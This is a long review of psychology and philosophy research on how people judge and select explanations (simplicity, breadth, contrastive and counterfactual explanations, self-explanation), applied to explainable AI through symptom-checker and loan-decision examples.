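Suppose a patient is tired and has lost weight. One explanation is that he has insomnia and a poor appetite, which arose separately. Another is that depression caused both. The second explanation has three causes instead of two, but leaves only the depression unexplained. People who count all the causes should prefer the first explanation, while people who count only the unexplained ones should prefer the second.

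Pacer and Lombrozo tested this with alien diseases. When an underlying disease could have caused two others, as depression does in the example, 83% of participants chose the explanation that included it. In a second version, the underlying disease caused only one other disease, which produced both symptoms. Including it added a cause but left the number of unexplained causes at one. Participants were then about evenly split, with 44% choosing the explanation with the additional cause, so the addition alone did not deter them.

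The experiment had usable data from only 36 participants, who might have assumed that two diseases rarely occur together by chance. A second experiment, with 291 participants, addressed this possibility by showing them how often the diseases occurred together in 120 aliens. They still favoured the explanation with fewer unexplained causes, by a little over 2 to 1 when the evidence was neutral. In both experiments, about half the people recruited failed checks on whether they had read and understood the material, so the results apply to fairly careful readers.

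An explanation can therefore become simpler in this sense while becoming longer. It may also become harder to take in, because the reader has more causes and more links between them to keep in mind.

### Breadth

Breadth, which some researchers call scope, is the number of facts that an explanation accounts for. Cheryl's case shows how it differs from simplicity.

| Explanation | Causes | Symptoms explained |
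|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 1 | 3 |
| Mononucleosis, no exercise and a virus | 3 | 3 |
| A virus | 1 | 1 |

Pregnancy explains all three symptoms with one cause. The virus is also a single cause but explains only the upset stomach, while the three-cause explanation covers all the symptoms but is less simple. Read and Marcus-Newhall found that participants preferred the virus when told only about the upset stomach, but strongly preferred pregnancy when told about all three symptoms.

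Probability could again be responsible, because three symptoms are stronger evidence of pregnancy than one symptom is of a virus. Lombrozo cites a study that avoided this problem by telling participants that the disease was definitely present. They still judged a disease to be a better explanation when it accounted for three symptoms rather than one.

Shimojo, Miwa and Terai (2020), in *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?*, varied both the simplicity and the breadth of explanations. In one experiment, 89 Japanese students estimated how likely a patient was to have a single disease or a pair of diseases, each of which explained either one symptom or two. The number of symptoms explained had a large effect on their estimates, but the number of diseases had no detectable effect. Shimojo and colleagues gave the students the probability of having both diseases, so the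 result agrees with Lombrozo's finding that the preference for one cause shrinks when people don't have to calculate.

An explanation that predicts more facts can seem worse when some of those facts haven't been checked. In an example from Lombrozo's 2016 review, the disease Vellereum always causes abnormal blood levels of alanine, while the disease Pythium always causes abnormal levels of both alanine and valine. A patient has abnormal alanine, and the valine result has not come back. If the diseases are equally common, the patient is equally likely to have either, but people tend to choose Vellereum. One proposed reason is that, because abnormal valine is rare, people assume the patient's level is normal and treat that guess as evidence against Pythium.

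### When people prefer more complex explanations

People often seem to prefer explanations with more causes when the question is about the real world. *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes experiments in which Zemla and colleagues (2017) used real questions, such as why China's population had not fallen after 35 years of a one-child policy. One short answer was that ethnic minorities and rural populations were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined the two. Zemla and colleagues also collected explanations from websites such as Reddit, and people rated the more complex ones more highly.

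This does not directly contradict the Zorg results. One disease fully accounts for Treda's symptoms, so a second would be redundant. Exemptions and longer lives could each account for part of China's population growth, so an answer that mentions both is more complete. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* supports this reading. Across 544 adults, the preference for simplicity was strongest when people chose between one cause and two causes that each explained a separate effect, as on Zorg. The preference was modest when the two causes together produced a single effect, and it reversed in another arrangement.

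Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains, which they call complexity matching. Their participants read about events such as a university's successful year, with one achievement in the simple version and three in the complex version. In the first study, 286 people predicted how complex a satisfying explanation would have to be, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 4.95 for simple events and 5.59 for complex ones.

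In a second study, people wrote their own explanations. Their explanations of complex events were longer than those of simpler events (31 words versus 26), and independent raters judged them more complex. But both kinds contained about 1.3 causes on average. The writers had elaborated on the causes they gave instead of adding new ones.

A third study asked 523 people how satisfied they were with explanations from the second study. Complexity made explanations more satisfying even for simple events, though only by about half as much as for complex events. If people only wanted an explanation to match the complexity of the event, complexity should have made explanations of simple events less satisfying. Lim and Oppenheimer conclude that people generally prefer complexity and also prefer explanations that match the event. The explanations differed more in elaboration than in the number of causes,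 so the result may reflect a liking for detail.

A longer description of an event might also lead readers to expect a longer explanation. Lim and Oppenheimer therefore ran a fourth study in which every description contained two details, either both good, both bad, or one of each. People expected the mixed events to need more complex explanations, with an average of 5.67 against 5.15. The differences are small throughout, but they are all in the same direction.

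### Simplicity and complexity as opposed cues

Bayes' rule suggests why people might value both simplicity and complexity. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) illustrates this with a plane crash. Suppose the landing system, the wings and the engine each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Before any other evidence, a landing-system failure is 1,000 times as likely as a failure of both wings and engine. Then a witness reports black smoke from the engine. Suppose the crash and the smoke together would be certain given the two failures, but would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance given a landing-system failure. The odds are then 10 to 1 in favour of the more complex explanation, because its better fit with the evidence outweighs its lower prior probability.

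Johnson and colleagues argue that people who lack such figures use simplicity as a cue to prior probability and complexity as a cue to fit. They tested this with invented diseases that "can" cause certain symptoms. One group judged whether a randomly chosen creature was more likely to have a single disease or a pair of diseases. Another group judged whether a creature with the single disease or one with the pair was more likely to develop both symptoms. On a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the pair), the first group averaged −2.19 and the second 1.41. People therefore thought the single disease was more common but the pair would produce the symptoms more reliably.

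If this account is right, complexity should matter less when the causes always produce their effects, because both explanations then fit perfectly. Johnson and colleagues found that participants favoured the single disease most strongly when the diseases always caused their symptoms, and less when they did so only some of the time. The diseases in Lombrozo's experiments always caused their symptoms, so her results probably overstate how much people prefer simplicity in everyday life, where few causes are so dependable.

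The preference also depends on the subject. Johnson and colleagues asked about prior probability and fit in four domains, with items that included ultraviolet waves, dieting, robots and volleyball teams. Negative scores again indicate a preference for the single cause.

| Domain | Prior probability | Fit to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | −1.11 | 0.10 |
| Biological | −0.90 | 0.29 |
| Artefacts | −0.75 | 0.75 |
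| Social | 0.08 | 1.00 |

Based on the social scores, we would expect people to prefer two causes for social events. But when other participants chose between complete explanations, they favoured the single cause in every domain, though least strongly in the social one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the exact probabilities given in that experiment may have made participants less likely to use complexity as a cue.

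### Why simplicity appeals

Researchers disagree about why people favour simple explanations. One view is that people use simplicity as a stand-in for probabilities they don't know or can't easily calculate. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested this view in two studies with 233 participants each. In the first, participants compared one disease with a pair of diseases as explanations for symptoms, and had to estimate every probability themselves. On average, they gave the single disease a prior probability of 33% and the pair 23%. They also thought the single disease was more likely to produce the symptoms, whereas Johnson and colleagues had found the opposite. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both results in a further study and traced the difference partly to wording that implied different things about whether the symptoms occur independently.

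After controlling for these estimates, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that simplicity still added about 28 points out of 100 to both an explanation's judged probability and how satisfying people found it. In the second study, participants were given the prior probabilities and likelihoods and only had to combine them. Simplicity's effect on judged probability fell to 13 points, while its effect on satisfaction was 24 points, not reliably different from before. People therefore seem to use simplicity as a cue to probability mainly when the probability is hard to work out, and to find simple explanations satisfying for some other reason as well.

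People might use simplicity to judge explanations because it saves effort or because it helps them be accurate. The preprint *Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* (2025) reports two studies that gave 766 participants one goal or the other. Participants used simplicity more when they aimed for accuracy, and they usually combined it with information about probability instead of substituting it for that information. Those who used simplicity made slower but more accurate judgments. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that simplicity is mainly a shortcut, though the link with accuracy is a correlation and does not prove that using simplicity improved judgment.

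Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes research that does link simplicity to efficiency. Participants preferred explanations with common, reliable causes, and they also judged simpler ways of reaching a goal to be faster and more effective. The conflict may be partly over the word "efficiency", since a person can put effort into working out which cause would produce an effect most efficiently.

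Another proposal is that people overlook causes that are absent. Neuroscience News' *Human Mind Prefers Simple Explanations Over Complex Truths* reports on a 2025 paper by Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, which distinguishes "agnostic" from "atheist" explanations. The agnostic explanation "the patient has A" leaves open whether the patient also has B or C. The atheist explanation "the patient has A, and neither B nor C" rules them out. The difference matters when B and C are common. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 30% of people have A, 50% have B and 50% have C, all independently:

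| Version | A | B and C | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | A |
| Atheist | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.175 | B and C |

In three studies, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave 982 participants "atheist" explanations, in which other possible causes are absent. Participants tended to reason as if the explanations were "agnostic", leaving open whether those causes were present. This could lead them to choose the simple explanation when the complex one was more probable. The bias shrank when the absence of a cause was necessary for the symptoms to appear, or when the absence was described as a cause with effects of its own.

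Ignoring absent causes cannot explain all the earlier results. Lombrozo calculated the odds in her 2007 experiments in the agnostic way, so a participant who ignored absent causes but calculated correctly would still have chosen the pair whenever it was more likely. The same is true of the patient with the rash and the cough.

The preprint *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* presents the most radical challenge by questioning whether the number of causes matters at all. Its studies tested for the simplicity bias separately in people's estimates of prior and posterior probabilities. They then changed how the complex explanation was described, or repeatedly exposed people to similar scenarios, while keeping the number of causes the same.

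The prior estimates favoured the complex explanation, because people made mathematical errors. For example, adding two probabilities of 5% instead of multiplying them would give 10% rather than 0.25%. The posterior estimates sometimes favoured the simple explanation, but this bias disappeared when the complex explanation was described more accessibly or when people had seen several similar scenarios. The preprint concludes that people may prefer explanations that are easier to process, which usually happen to have fewer causes.

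Some older results fit this conclusion. Lombrozo's 2016 review describes a version of the disease task designed for young children, with clearer numbers and mechanisms. Children aged four to six favoured the single cause, but adults showed no preference for it. Most of Lombrozo's students also chose the pair once she told them how common it was.

Pacer and Lombrozo's results are harder to explain by ease of processing, since 83% of their participants chose an explanation with more causes and more links. But the alternative, though shorter, may not have been easier to process, because it contained a negation. It stated that the alien did not have the underlying disease and had developed the other two independently.

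People also tended to choose the simpler of two explanations for uncertain data in preregistered experiments reported in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making* (Piasini, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Their choices matched statistical theories that penalise an explanation for being too flexible, because a flexible explanation can fit noise as well as real patterns. The preference persisted even when it made people do worse. Flexibility is different from the number of causes, so people could have a real preference for inflexible explanations even if the bias on Zorg came from the difficulty of processing two diseases at once.

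Whichever account is right, the designer of a symptom checker can reduce the bias by having the system do the calculation for the user. If the system flags both B and C, it could show her that about 25 in 10,000 people have both, while 20 have A, rather than leaving her to compare three separate base rates.

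## Which causes should an explanation mention and which should it leave out?

In the experiments on simplicity, participants chose between explanations with one, two or three causes. Real events have far more. The woman with the tight chest received the advice "See a doctor today" because her chest tightens during exertion and she is over 50. She also received it because the designers set the age limit at 50 rather than 60, she answered the questions honestly, her phone had power and somebody had told her about the symptom checker. Each of these has causes of its own. Nobody could state them all, so anyone who explains the advice has to choose which to mention.

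Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, think people have a good reason for singling out some of an event's causes. They quote and disagree with two philosophers who treated this selection as unimportant. John Stuart Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it. David Lewis called singling out one cause "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about how people do it.

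### Why this and not that?

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses a famine in India. A farmer there may explain it by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization may explain it by the government's failure to store enough food. They agree about the facts but ask different questions. The farmer wants to know why there is a famine this year and not in other years, while the official wants to know why there is one in India and not in other countries that had a drought.

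A contrastive explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?" by citing what made the difference. Philosophers call the "that" the foil. According to Lipton, the explainer should cite a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil. He based this on Mill's method for discovering causes, which compares a case where something happens with a similar case where it doesn't.

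The symptom checker's advice shows how the right answer depends on the foil. Suppose the system has a second rule, which outputs "Call an ambulance" if the tightness continues at rest. The woman's tightness stops when she rests.

| Why did she get "See a doctor today"... | What made the difference |
|---|---|
| when her brother, who is 44 and has the same tightness, did not? | She is over 50. |
| when her neighbour, who is 60 and only slept badly, did not? | Her chest tightens during exertion. |
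| and not "Call an ambulance"? | The tightness stops when she rests. |

Her age answers the first question but not the second, because the neighbour is over 50 too. Each answer is also short because it leaves out everything the two cases share, so the reader has less to combine.

Lipton defended his account against two others. One holds that people explain why the event happened and then point out that it ruled out the foil. This fails when the event and the foil could both have happened, as with the woman and her brother, who could both have received the advice. The other, Lewis's, requires a cause of the event that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University in 1979 and not to Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton replied that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still meet Lewis's condition but would no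 longer explain his choice. Lipton's account correctly excludes it, because both universities would have invited him.

Two cases usually differ in more than one way, which Lipton recognised as a problem. Some differences are easy to dismiss because the outcome would have been the same without them. *Different Senses of “Contrastive Explanation”* (2022) describes a philosopher whose friend bought a house when the philosopher did not. The friend has a better-paid job and black shoes, while the philosopher's shoes are red. Only the job explains the purchase, because the friend would have bought the house whatever colour the shoes were. But this test doesn't tell an explainer which differences to mention when several matter.

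Most people who ask "why?" do not say what alternative, or foil, they are comparing the event with. The psychologist Denis Hilton argues in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991) that they nearly always have one in mind. He gives the example of asking why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan. If the foil is defeating Japan by conventional means, the answer is the justification given for the decision, that an island-by-island campaign would have killed hundreds of thousands of people. If the foil is bombing North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation from Japan's allies. An explanation can therefore be judged only as an answer to a particular question.

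Hilton reviews experiments that support this account. Participants explained events such as John laughing at a comedian. They tended to cite something about John if nobody else had laughed, something about the comedian if John laughed at no other comedian, and something about the occasion if John had never laughed at this comedian before. Combinations of causes, such as John and the comedian together, made up 61% and 48% of the answers in two experiments that listed them as options, but 35% and 37% in two where participants wrote their own answers. People may therefore leave out a joint cause because nobody has suggested it to them.

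### Unusual causes

When several causes made a difference, people often cite the abnormal one. "Abnormal" can mean statistically rare or contrary to a rule. In an experiment that Hitchcock and Knobe describe, participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors may not. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down a message. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about who caused the problem, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was 5.2 that the professor caused it and 2.8 that the assistant did, although the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had not taken one.

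Hitchcock and Knobe argue that this habit is useful because it directs people to causes they could sensibly change. A student who failed a test would have avoided the grade if a lion had eaten the teacher or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the thought about drinking helps her next time. Likewise, the best way to prevent the pen shortage is to make professors follow the rule.

Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, found the same preference with billiard balls, which people don't blame. This suggests that participants weren't simply blaming the professor. In the animations, two balls rolled towards a third, and each had to pass a barrier. One barrier let balls through 80% of the time, the other only 20%. Both balls got through, and the third ball rolled through a gate. Participants chose which of the two balls to cite as the reason. Other participants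 saw two employees set off a motion detector, one of them against the boss's instructions.

The results depended on how the causes combined. When both causes were necessary, 89% of participants cited the abnormal one. When either would have been enough, only 32% did, and most cited the normal one. The pattern was much the same for balls and employees. The rule "cite what is unusual" is therefore too simple for explainers.

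### What listeners infer from the choice

Because people select causes in a regular way, a listener can learn more from an explanation than it states. Kirfel and colleagues give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to enter medical school. She is good at one subject and bad at the other, but her flatmate has forgotten which. When Suzy says, "I got into med school because I passed anatomy!", the flatmate can infer that anatomy was the subject she was likely to fail.

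Kirfel and colleagues told 154 participants which ball or employee another person had cited as the cause, and asked which of two scenes that person had seen. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that the cited cause was the abnormal one, answers averaged 85 when both causes were necessary for the outcome and 41 when either alone was enough.

In a second experiment, 143 participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer how the causes combined. Bayes' rule gives the answer they should have reached. In this experiment, people cited the abnormal cause 87% of the time when both causes were necessary and 33% of the time when either was enough. If a listener considers the two arrangements equally likely beforehand and then hears someone cite the abnormal cause, the probability that both causes were necessary is:

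(0.87 × 0.5) ÷ (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725

Participants averaged 74 out of 100. Kirfel and colleagues think listeners ask themselves what they would have said in each situation, and do not suggest that anyone did the calculation. Participants did tend to interpret the explanation in line with their own earlier choices.

Such inferences can also help people discover a hidden rule. In *Functional rule inference from causal selection explanations* (2024), participants watched random draws from urns and tried to work out which combinations produced a certain outcome. Those who also learned which draw somebody had selected as the cause came closer to the rule than those who saw only the draws or received other information about which causes were relevant.

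The theory is less successful when explainers have to work out what happened before they can explain it. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (2025), 284 participants explained outcomes without seeing all the causes. They inferred the unseen causes from the evidence and selected among causes in familiar ways, but their preferences departed from the theory's predictions in important ways.

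A program that always cites the input with the largest weight does not select causes as people do. Suppose nearly everyone who uses the symptom checker has a tight chest, and the program tells the woman that she got her advice "because your chest is tight". She could wrongly infer that the tightness was the unusual part of her report, when her age was.

### What the listener lacks

These inferences rest on a general rule of conversation, that speakers should give listeners the information they lack and no more. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers try to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and Hilton applies these maxims to explanations. An explanation of a forest fire can therefore leave out oxygen, because listeners already assume it was present. But it should mention oxygen if the fire happened in a laboratory where engineers keep oxygen out.

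*Attribution in conversational context* tested whether explainers adapt to what the listener knows. Participants explained a boy's crime to someone who already knew about either his personality or his circumstances, and they tended to focus on whichever the listener did not know about. Participants who habitually adjust their behaviour to their company were no more likely than others to do this, and perhaps less likely.

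Selection may also serve learning. In their review *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) report that people are more curious about the answer to a "why" question when they expect to learn something useful from it, and more satisfied with an explanation when it seems to support useful learning. Lombrozo and Liquin acknowledge that these perceptions of usefulness are imperfect.

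### From psychology to AI

These ideas reached AI research largely through the computer scientist Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which he circulated in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019. Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He complained that most researchers who built explanations for AI systems relied on their own intuitions about what a good one was, although experts on a model are poorly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He highlighted four findings:

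- People ask why one thing happened instead of another.
- They expect one or two selected causes and not a complete list.
- Citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes.
- Explanations are part of a conversation and depend on what the explainer thinks the listener believes.

Miller's third point is that a statistic such as "80% of people with your symptoms get this advice" is unsatisfying without a cause that accounts for it. He still accepts that an explanation should be true and likely.

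Almost all of this evidence came from people explaining things to one another or judging short stories. Other experiments test whether the same principles help users of AI systems, and most of these concern counterfactual explanations.

### Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in 2017. They wanted people to be able to understand and contest a decision without needing access to the inner workings of the system. To generate such an explanation, a program looks for the smallest change to the input that produces the desired output:

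minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = desired output

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed input, f is the system and d measures the distance between the inputs.

Suppose a bank's system approves a loan if the amount is no more than a quarter of the applicant's annual income. A man who earns $40,000 asks for $12,000 and is refused. He would have got the loan if he had asked for $10,000 or earned $48,000. A program that selects the smallest change in dollars will give him the first counterfactual, because asking for $2,000 less is a smaller change than earning $8,000 more. If he needs $12,000 to buy a van, the second may be more useful to him. The program selects a cause by the size of the change and doesn't take into account what he wanted to find out.

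Researchers have developed more than a hundred such methods, mostly without testing them on users. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared counterfactual with causal wording. For example, a bank might tell a refused loan applicant that it would have approved "a lower amount" (counterfactual), or that it refused because the amount was high (causal). The four experiments had 731 participants and covered a familiar subject (alcohol and driving) and an unfamiliar one (chemical safety).

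Participants judged counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones, but predicted the AI system's decisions no more accurately with them. Celar (2023) reports in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* that when participants had to make the decisions themselves, counterfactual explanations did lead to more accurate decisions, but only if the AI system's decisions were correct.

Greta Warren, Ruth Byrne and Mark Keane found a similar split in *Categorical and Continuous Features in Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems* (2023). Their 127 participants used a simulated app that determined whether someone who had been drinking was under the legal driving limit. Participants predicted the app's output better with counterfactual explanations than with no explanation, but no better than with causal explanations. They still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted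 them more. A second study with 211 participants had the same results.

The wording of the explanations may account for this. Users can tell from either loan explanation that the amount mattered and in which direction, but not what the limit was. They need the limit to predict the decision for another applicant, and "if you had asked for $10,000" would tell them more about it than "a lower amount". In a 2024 talk, *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, Byrne likewise concluded that people's preferences do not fully match the accuracy of their predictions.

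Counterfactual explanations can also give people false beliefs about the world. After reading them, people are more likely to think that the features an AI system uses are real causes, even though those features may only be correlated with the outcome. Reminding people of this reduces the effect.

### Anticipating the user's mistake

A counterfactual explanation concerns a change to the input, while a contrastive explanation can compare two outputs for the same input. The two kinds differ little if the only outputs are "approved" and "refused". With seven possible outputs, the explainer has to choose a foil, the output to compare with the actual one. Many programs use the output that the model rated second. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, used the answer that a person would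 probably have given.

Buçinca and colleagues had participants select the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggested pilates. The one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates. The contrastive explanation included the point that resistance training may build more muscle, then focused on flexibility, where pilates is better. The researchers predicted the likely human answer using a model trained on choices that other people had made without help.

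The researchers analysed data from 628 participants, who answered five questions alone, then 14 with their assigned form of help, then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five questions they answered correctly, adjusted for their scores on the first five. It also shows overreliance, the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that they accepted.

| Help | Correct afterwards | Overreliance |
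|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted human choice | 47% | 58% |

Participants learned significantly more from the contrast with their predicted choice than from the one-sided explanation, by eight percentage points, or less than half a question out of five. The advantage over a contrast with a random exercise was only marginally significant, so it is uncertain how much accurately predicting the user's mistake helped. Buçinca and colleagues note that even a random exercise was a fairly sensible alternative in this task.

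Contrastive explanations did not improve decisions while the AI was helping. Participants were right 56% of the time with the predicted contrast and 58% with the one-sided explanation. They accepted the AI's wrong suggestions just as often. One possible reason is that whenever the simulated AI's suggestion was wrong, the alternative it was contrasted with was also wrong, and usually worse.

People also could not tell how much they had learned, since their scores were unrelated to how competent they felt. The experiment tested members of the public on one task, immediately after practice. It is therefore evidence that contrastive explanations can teach users something, but not that they protect users from an AI system's errors.

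### When the missing cause is the one the user needed

An explainer who selects causes may leave out one that matters to the user. Suppose the bank lends up to a third of an applicant's income in most postcodes but only a quarter in the man's postcode. A third of his $40,000 income is about $13,300, so he would have got his $12,000 loan in most other postcodes. The explanation "If you had asked for $10,000, we would have approved your loan" is true, but it doesn't mention the postcode rule. He will probably accept it and ask for less, though he might have complained if he had known about the rule. The bank also has a motive to choose the foil that embarrasses it least.

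Defenders of contrastive explanation can reply that a user can ask about more than one contrast. If explanations are part of a conversation, the man should be able to ask why his cousin across the river got the same loan on the same income, and the answer would have to mention the postcode. The user would then choose the foil, so the system would not need to guess it.

Having users supply the foil has drawbacks, however. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants who had to choose an exercise first and then read why the AI's choice was better felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil from the start. They also did not learn significantly more than participants who received one-sided explanations. A system that offers further contrasts on request might avoid these feelings, because users would not see a criticism of every choice they make.

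The larger difficulty is that people can only ask about causes they suspect. Boger and Franconeri found that many people reading bar graphs miss an important comparison even when all the numbers are in front of them. The man will not ask about his postcode unless he has a cousin across the river or knows that the system uses addresses. The bank could help by listing every input the system used next to the one it chose to explain, so he would at least know what he could ask about.

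## What does explaining do for learning?

Suppose the bank tells the man that it refused his loan because $12,000 is more than a quarter of his income. The explanation is about one application, but he can use it to work out that he could borrow $15,000 if he earned $60,000. According to Lombrozo, explanations are useful largely because they carry over to new cases. To explain something, a person has to connect it to what they already believe and treat it as an instance of a general pattern, which they can then apply to cases they haven't seen.

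Her 2006 review gives the example of a disease found in herring and tuna. Most people are more likely to expect it in wolffish than in dolphins, because wolffish are more similar to herring and tuna. Fishing experts rely less on similarity. If they suppose that tuna catch the disease by eating infected herring, they expect it in dolphins too, since dolphins also eat herring.

Experts differ from other people in more than their explanations. Rehder's experiments with the invented Kehoe ants are a fairer test because he supplied the explanations. In those experiments too, participants who had an explanation largely stopped relying on similarity.

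The explanations also changed what participants treated as good evidence. People are normally more confident that a property is widespread after seeing it in two very different ants than in two similar ones. When Rehder's participants had an explanation, this preference for varied evidence disappeared. Ignoring variety saves effort if the explanation is right, but it also removes a check that might have exposed a wrong one.

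### Explaining to oneself

People also learn by explaining material to themselves, which psychologists call the self-explanation effect. Michelene Chi and colleagues described it in 1989, after observing students studying worked physics problems. The students who later solved more problems had explained more of the steps to themselves.

This might only have meant that good students explain more, so in 1994 Chi and colleagues prompted some students to explain a text about the circulatory system and had others read it twice. *The Instrumental Value of Explanations* (Lombrozo, 2011) reports that the students who explained did better both on questions the text answered directly and on questions that required inference.

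Explaining can help even three-year-olds. Jennifer Amsterlaw and Henry Wellman asked children where a bear would look for an object that someone had moved while it slept. Children of this age usually point to the new location, because they don't yet understand that the bear has a false belief. Two groups worked through 24 such problems and learned the correct answers. One group had to explain every answer, and the other had to explain only half. The first group improved more, and only that group succeeded on a new type of problem. But its training was also spread over more sessions, which may have helped by itself.

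In 2018, Kiran Bisra and colleagues published a meta-analysis that combined 69 comparisons between learners who were prompted to explain and learners who were not. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023), a summary for teachers, the prompted learners scored an average of 0.55 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, the average prompted learner did better than about 71% of those without prompts.

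The effect averaged 0.79 when learners studied a text, 0.48 when they solved problems and 0.36 when they studied worked examples. It also varied with the type of prompt, as Clearing House Unterricht shows. The average was 0.87 for prompts to conceptualise the material, 0.42 for prompts to justify something and 0.19 for prompts to reflect on one's own understanding, though the last figure comes from just three comparisons. These averages come from different experiments with different learners, so they are only a rough guide to which prompt to choose.

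Most of the evidence on self-explanation comes from tests taken soon after studying. *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning* (Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr, 2017) found small to moderate immediate benefits, which were larger when learners had help producing good explanations. It found much less evidence that self-explanation reliably helps in classrooms or that the benefit lasts.

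### The search for a rule

Explaining might help learners by making them pay more attention, revealing gaps in their knowledge or leading them to connect new material with what they already know. In *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo (2010) tested the more specific idea that explaining makes people look for a pattern that covers every case.

Their participants studied eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the four glorps had square bodies and three of the four drents had round ones, so body shape was an obvious clue that was right 75% of the time. The feet were a perfect clue but a subtler one, because each robot had a different foot shape. Participants had to notice that all the glorps' feet were pointed and all the drents' feet were flat.

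In three experiments with 510 participants in total, one group explained why robots might be glorps or drents. The other group described the robots, thought aloud or studied however they liked. The table shows how participants said the two kinds of robot differed. The remaining participants gave another answer or none.

| Task of the other group | Foot rule: explainers | Foot rule: other group | Body shape: explainers | Body shape: other group |
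|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe | 35% | 8% | 19% | 53% |
| Think aloud | 40% | 13% | 24% | 33% |
| Study freely | 28% | 13% | 15% | 32% |

In every experiment, explainers found the foot rule at least twice as often as people who did not explain, although most explainers still missed it. Attention to the feet cannot account for the difference, because people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than explainers did. The describers tended to name each shape, such as a triangle or a square, whereas explainers more often used general terms such as "pointy".

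The instruction to explain did not give participants the idea that there was a rule to find. In the third experiment, Williams and Lombrozo asked them how likely it was that a single feature separated all the glorps from all the drents. The average answer was 38% among explainers and 42% among those who studied freely.

Many people explain without being told to. Of the 60 who studied freely, 23 said they had been trying to explain why the robots were glorps or drents. Five of these 23 found the foot rule, compared with three of the other 37.

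To find a rule, a learner must think of it and then check it against the cases. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* (2020) separates these two steps in a similar task and reports that explaining helps learners think of the rule. This fits the robot task, where the foot rule takes seconds to check once someone has thought of it.

Explaining does not improve every kind of learning. People who described the robots were better at recognising most of the ones they had seen than people who explained them. Cristine Legare and Lombrozo gave preschool children a toy with coloured gears that connected a crank to a fan. Children who explained the toy learned more about how it worked, while children who only observed it remembered details such as the colour of a gear better. A user who needs to remember the exact age limit in the symptom checker's rule may therefore gain little from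 explaining the rule to herself.

### When the pattern has exceptions

If explaining makes people look for broad patterns, it should hurt learning when a pattern is unreliable. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments that confirmed this prediction.

In the first, 240 participants learned to sort ten vehicles into two kinds, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had its own colour, so participants could sort them all correctly by memorising the colours. The kinds also followed a pattern, with Daxes suited to cold climates and Kezes to warm ones. For half the participants, this pattern had two exceptions in each round of ten, and the exceptions changed from round to round.

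Participants continued until they sorted all ten vehicles correctly in one round or completed 15 rounds. When the pattern had exceptions, 52% of those who explained never reached a perfect round, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Explainers learned the climate features better and the colours worse. They could have solved the task by memorising ten colours, but they were looking for a more general pattern.

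In the second experiment, 164 participants learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Names and photographs identified each person, and age and personality were associated with giving. One group explained each person's behaviour as they learned it, while the other expected to explain it later. When the associations held for everyone, the two groups made about the same number of errors. When there were exceptions, the group that explained while learning made more errors, particularly about the exceptions. They still made more errors in the fifth and last round.

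Williams and colleagues point out that ignoring exceptions is sometimes sensible, because a noisy pattern can still be worth learning. A student who overgeneralises a little in mathematics or science may still learn more overall. Overgeneralising is more dangerous for users of an AI system whose behaviour has many exceptions. Someone who explains a few of the symptom checker's outputs to herself might conclude that everyone over 50 with a tight chest should see a doctor today, and miss the cases in which the advice is to call an ambulance.

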